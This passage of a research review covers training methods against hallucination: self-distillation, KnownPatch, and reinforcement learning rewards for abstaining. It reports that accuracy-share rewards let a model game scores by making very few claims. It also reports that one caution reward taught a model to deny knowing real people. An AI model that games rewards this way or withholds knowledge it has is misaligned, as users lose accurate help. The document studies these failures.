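Kaplan and colleagues, who blame forgetting for much of the harm, let the model learn new facts during SFT but restrain how far it drifts. They call their remedy self-distillation. First, they train the model for one epoch on facts it knows, so that it learns the format of the answers. They freeze a copy at that point, then continue training on known and unknown facts together with an added penalty:

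L = L_SFT + λ × KL(frozen copy‖model)

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second grows as the model's probabilities move away from the frozen copy's. The team set λ to 1.

A simplified calculation shows how the model can still learn. Suppose the frozen copy gives Greece a probability of 5 percent as the location of the invented Bergadena, and Italy 60 percent. If we ignore the temperature setting in the actual method, the combined loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the frozen copy's and those of the training answer, which gives Greece 100 percent. Greece then gets 52.5 percent and Italy 30 percent. The model answers "Greece", but ordinary SFT would keep raising that answer's probability toward 100 percent.

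Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on other known facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts (within 1.5 points). Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well, with final accuracy between 78 and 84 percent, compared with 91 percent for self-distillation.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy for developers who want the expert's style but don't need the facts. They trained only the attention layers, which move information between parts of the text, and froze the rest. The model learned the answer format but only about 1 percent of the new facts, and its accuracy on other known facts ended at 93.1 percent.

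Both remedies also worked on the 15,000 Alpaca instructions. The preferred rate is the share of answers that an automated judge favored in AlpacaEval.

| Training on Alpaca | Preferred rate (%) | Final accuracy on known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Self-distillation therefore did not reduce answer quality here, though the frozen copy also has to process every training example. But the team tested only facts the model had known beforehand. This omission is especially worrying for attention-only training, because in the first experiment the model trained on 8,000 confident answers but learned almost none of them. Gao and Schulman would expect it to learn to guess in this situation, and its high score on known facts can't rule that out.

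Dang and colleagues propose KnownPatch, a protection that takes even less work because it changes only the order of the examples. The model trains on unfamiliar facts first, and familiar ones make up the last 5, 10 or 20 percent of training. With 20 percent, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Even with 5 percent, the model did much better than one trained on the same examples in random order.

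According to the team, training on unfamiliar facts makes the model pay less attention to the name in a question and more to the surrounding words. A model that gives less weight to "Darreus Hsiao" in "When was Darreus Hsiao born?" can still produce a plausible year. Familiar examples restore attention to the name. KnownPatch also helped with kinds of facts that the final examples didn't cover, so it seems to do more than improve recall of the particular facts in those examples.

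They also found that unfamiliar facts did more damage when the training data contained no familiar facts of the same kind. A developer who includes the birth years of obscure chemists should therefore include those of some famous chemists too.

KnownPatch puts familiar facts last in training, so developers must first probe the model to identify them, though this takes far less probing than matching every answer. The main tests again covered facts the model already knew. They don't show how many new facts the model retains after the final part of training, or whether ending with confident answers makes it less likely to abstain.

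What a model knows can also change during training, so a probe of the base model is slightly out of date by the time SFT is half finished. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2 7B only on facts it sometimes got right, then tested it on the rest. About 31 percent of the facts it had barely known moved to a better-known category, as did about 3 percent of those it had not known at all. About 21 percent of the facts it had known best moved to a less well-known one. Some of these changes reflect chance in the tests. Li and colleagues then trained the model on the facts that were now partly known and replayed some well-known ones. They report that this increased the knowledge gained in that stage by 24 percent.

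### Scoring the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning comes after SFT and trains the model on answers it writes itself. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −λ and abstaining 0. A model with probability p of being right then scores p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, so answering beats abstaining only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With no penalty, this threshold is zero, and a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. In a long answer, a developer can score each claim separately, so that the model learns to include a date only if it is fairly sure of it.

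Many developers use rewards with no penalty, giving 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects refusals. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and told them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct refused 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards.

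The team then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by altering real problems, for example by deleting the speaker's talking speed from a question about the length of a speech. Only a refusal earned a point on these problems. The table compares training with and without them.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Other unanswerable questions refused | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
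|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems. The smallest model barely changed until 30 percent of its training problems were unanswerable. The largest losses in accuracy were on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition with only 40 problems. No model lost more than 5 points on any of the other four mathematics tests.

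The reward only trains the model to refuse questions that nobody can answer, which is different from refusing a question whose answer the model never learned. The results are therefore less encouraging for factual questions than they look. Training contained only mathematics and the third column covers general questions, but those questions, such as where all aliens are located, are also ones nobody can answer.

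To see why, let q be the model's estimate of the chance that a problem has no answer, and let a be its chance of solving the problem if an answer exists. The average reward is (1 − q)a for answering and q for refusing. For the opening year of an obscure bridge, q is practically zero, because every bridge in use opened in some year. Guessing therefore has a higher average reward than refusing, even with a 1 percent chance of being right. A penalty for wrong answers would change this, but Song and colleagues didn't include one. All their tests with answerable questions were in mathematics, so they also don't show how many ordinary factual questions the models would have refused.

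For facts, the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B are more informative. Becker and colleagues gave each checkpoint the same biography test they gave their matched model. The counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 |
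| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 |
| Recall Rewrite, SFT only | 120 | 3,730 | 4,200 |

Later training more than halved the number of unsupported claims and slightly increased the number of supported ones. Most of the improvement came from DPO, and the stages used different data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of scoring the model's answers. It does show that refusals can survive reinforcement learning. On WildHalu, 76.6 to 78.5 percent of claims were supported across the three official versions, compared with 82.7 percent for the matched model.

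Rewarding accuracy can also give disappointing results. Liu and colleagues retested a method from Kang and Wallace's team that uses reinforcement learning to make long answers more factual. In the retest, the model made about 21 claims per biography, and 33.2 percent were true, hardly more than the 32.7 percent for ordinary SFT. The original version had scored higher, but it made only 2.7 claims per biography. If the reward depends only on the share of claims that are true, a model can score well by saying very little. Adding points for each true claim and deducting points for each false one removes that incentive.

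In a small experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the pseudonymous developer kalomaze rewarded Qwen3 8B for doubting invented researchers and for giving substantial answers about real ones. In the first attempts, which had an unbalanced mix of the two kinds of question and no upper limit on the reward, the model increasingly denied knowing real people. Balancing the questions and aiming for typical scores instead of the highest possible ones fixed this. Invented people are only a stand-in for real people the model never learned about, but the failed runs show that a reward for caution can easily teach a model to withhold what it knows.

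Scoring lets a developer use the expert's knowledge to grade answers and keep the same rule for each new model. But it needs reliable checks of the model's claims and far more computation than SFT on a few thousand examples. Song and colleagues used about 150 hours of processing on A100 chips for each of their larger models. As with removable adapters, the user doesn't get facts the model never had.

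### Which combinations researchers have tested

These methods act at different stages, so a developer could use several at once. WebGPT was an early test of combining supplied sources with scoring. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by a reward model, over a single answer from the model trained only on demonstrations in 68 percent of comparisons. Adding reinforcement learning to that model instead led judges to prefer its answers in 58 percent. Combining reinforcement learning with picking the best answer was hardly better than picking the best answer alone, perhaps because both relied on the same reward model. The judges compared overall quality, so these results don't show how much each step reduced fabrication.

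Liu and colleagues also combined their adapters with training the model to abstain. For some questions, they left the relevant fact out of the knowledge adapter and changed the target answer to "I don't know". Compared with abstention training on real questions, this raised the share of questions the model answered correctly, among those whose answers it knew, from 53.2 to 54.9 percent, and lowered mistaken abstentions from 35.5 to 33.6 percent. The model still declined about a third of the questions it could have answered, even though the team fully controlled what it knew during training.

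The most obvious combination is to train on matched answers first and then use reinforcement learning that rewards factual accuracy. Becker and colleagues say it remains open whether the gains would add up. The choice of reward would matter a great deal, because matched demonstrations teach a model to abstain, and Song and colleagues found that ordinary rewards can remove most of that behavior. A developer who doesn't penalize guessing in the second stage may lose much of the benefit of matching.

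Self-distillation could also conflict with abstention training. The penalty keeps the model close to the frozen copy, so if that copy answers every question, the penalty will make it harder for the model to learn to say "I don't know". Teaching some abstentions before freezing the copy might avoid this, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test it. Adding KnownPatch to self-distillation may help little, since both protect the same stored facts.

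Supplying sources probably combines best with the other methods, because it reduces the number of facts the model must recall. The developer would then need matching, adapters or penalties only for claims that the sources don't cover. WebGPT's answers to TruthfulQA suggest that the model would still need separate training to abstain when a search finds nothing reliable.
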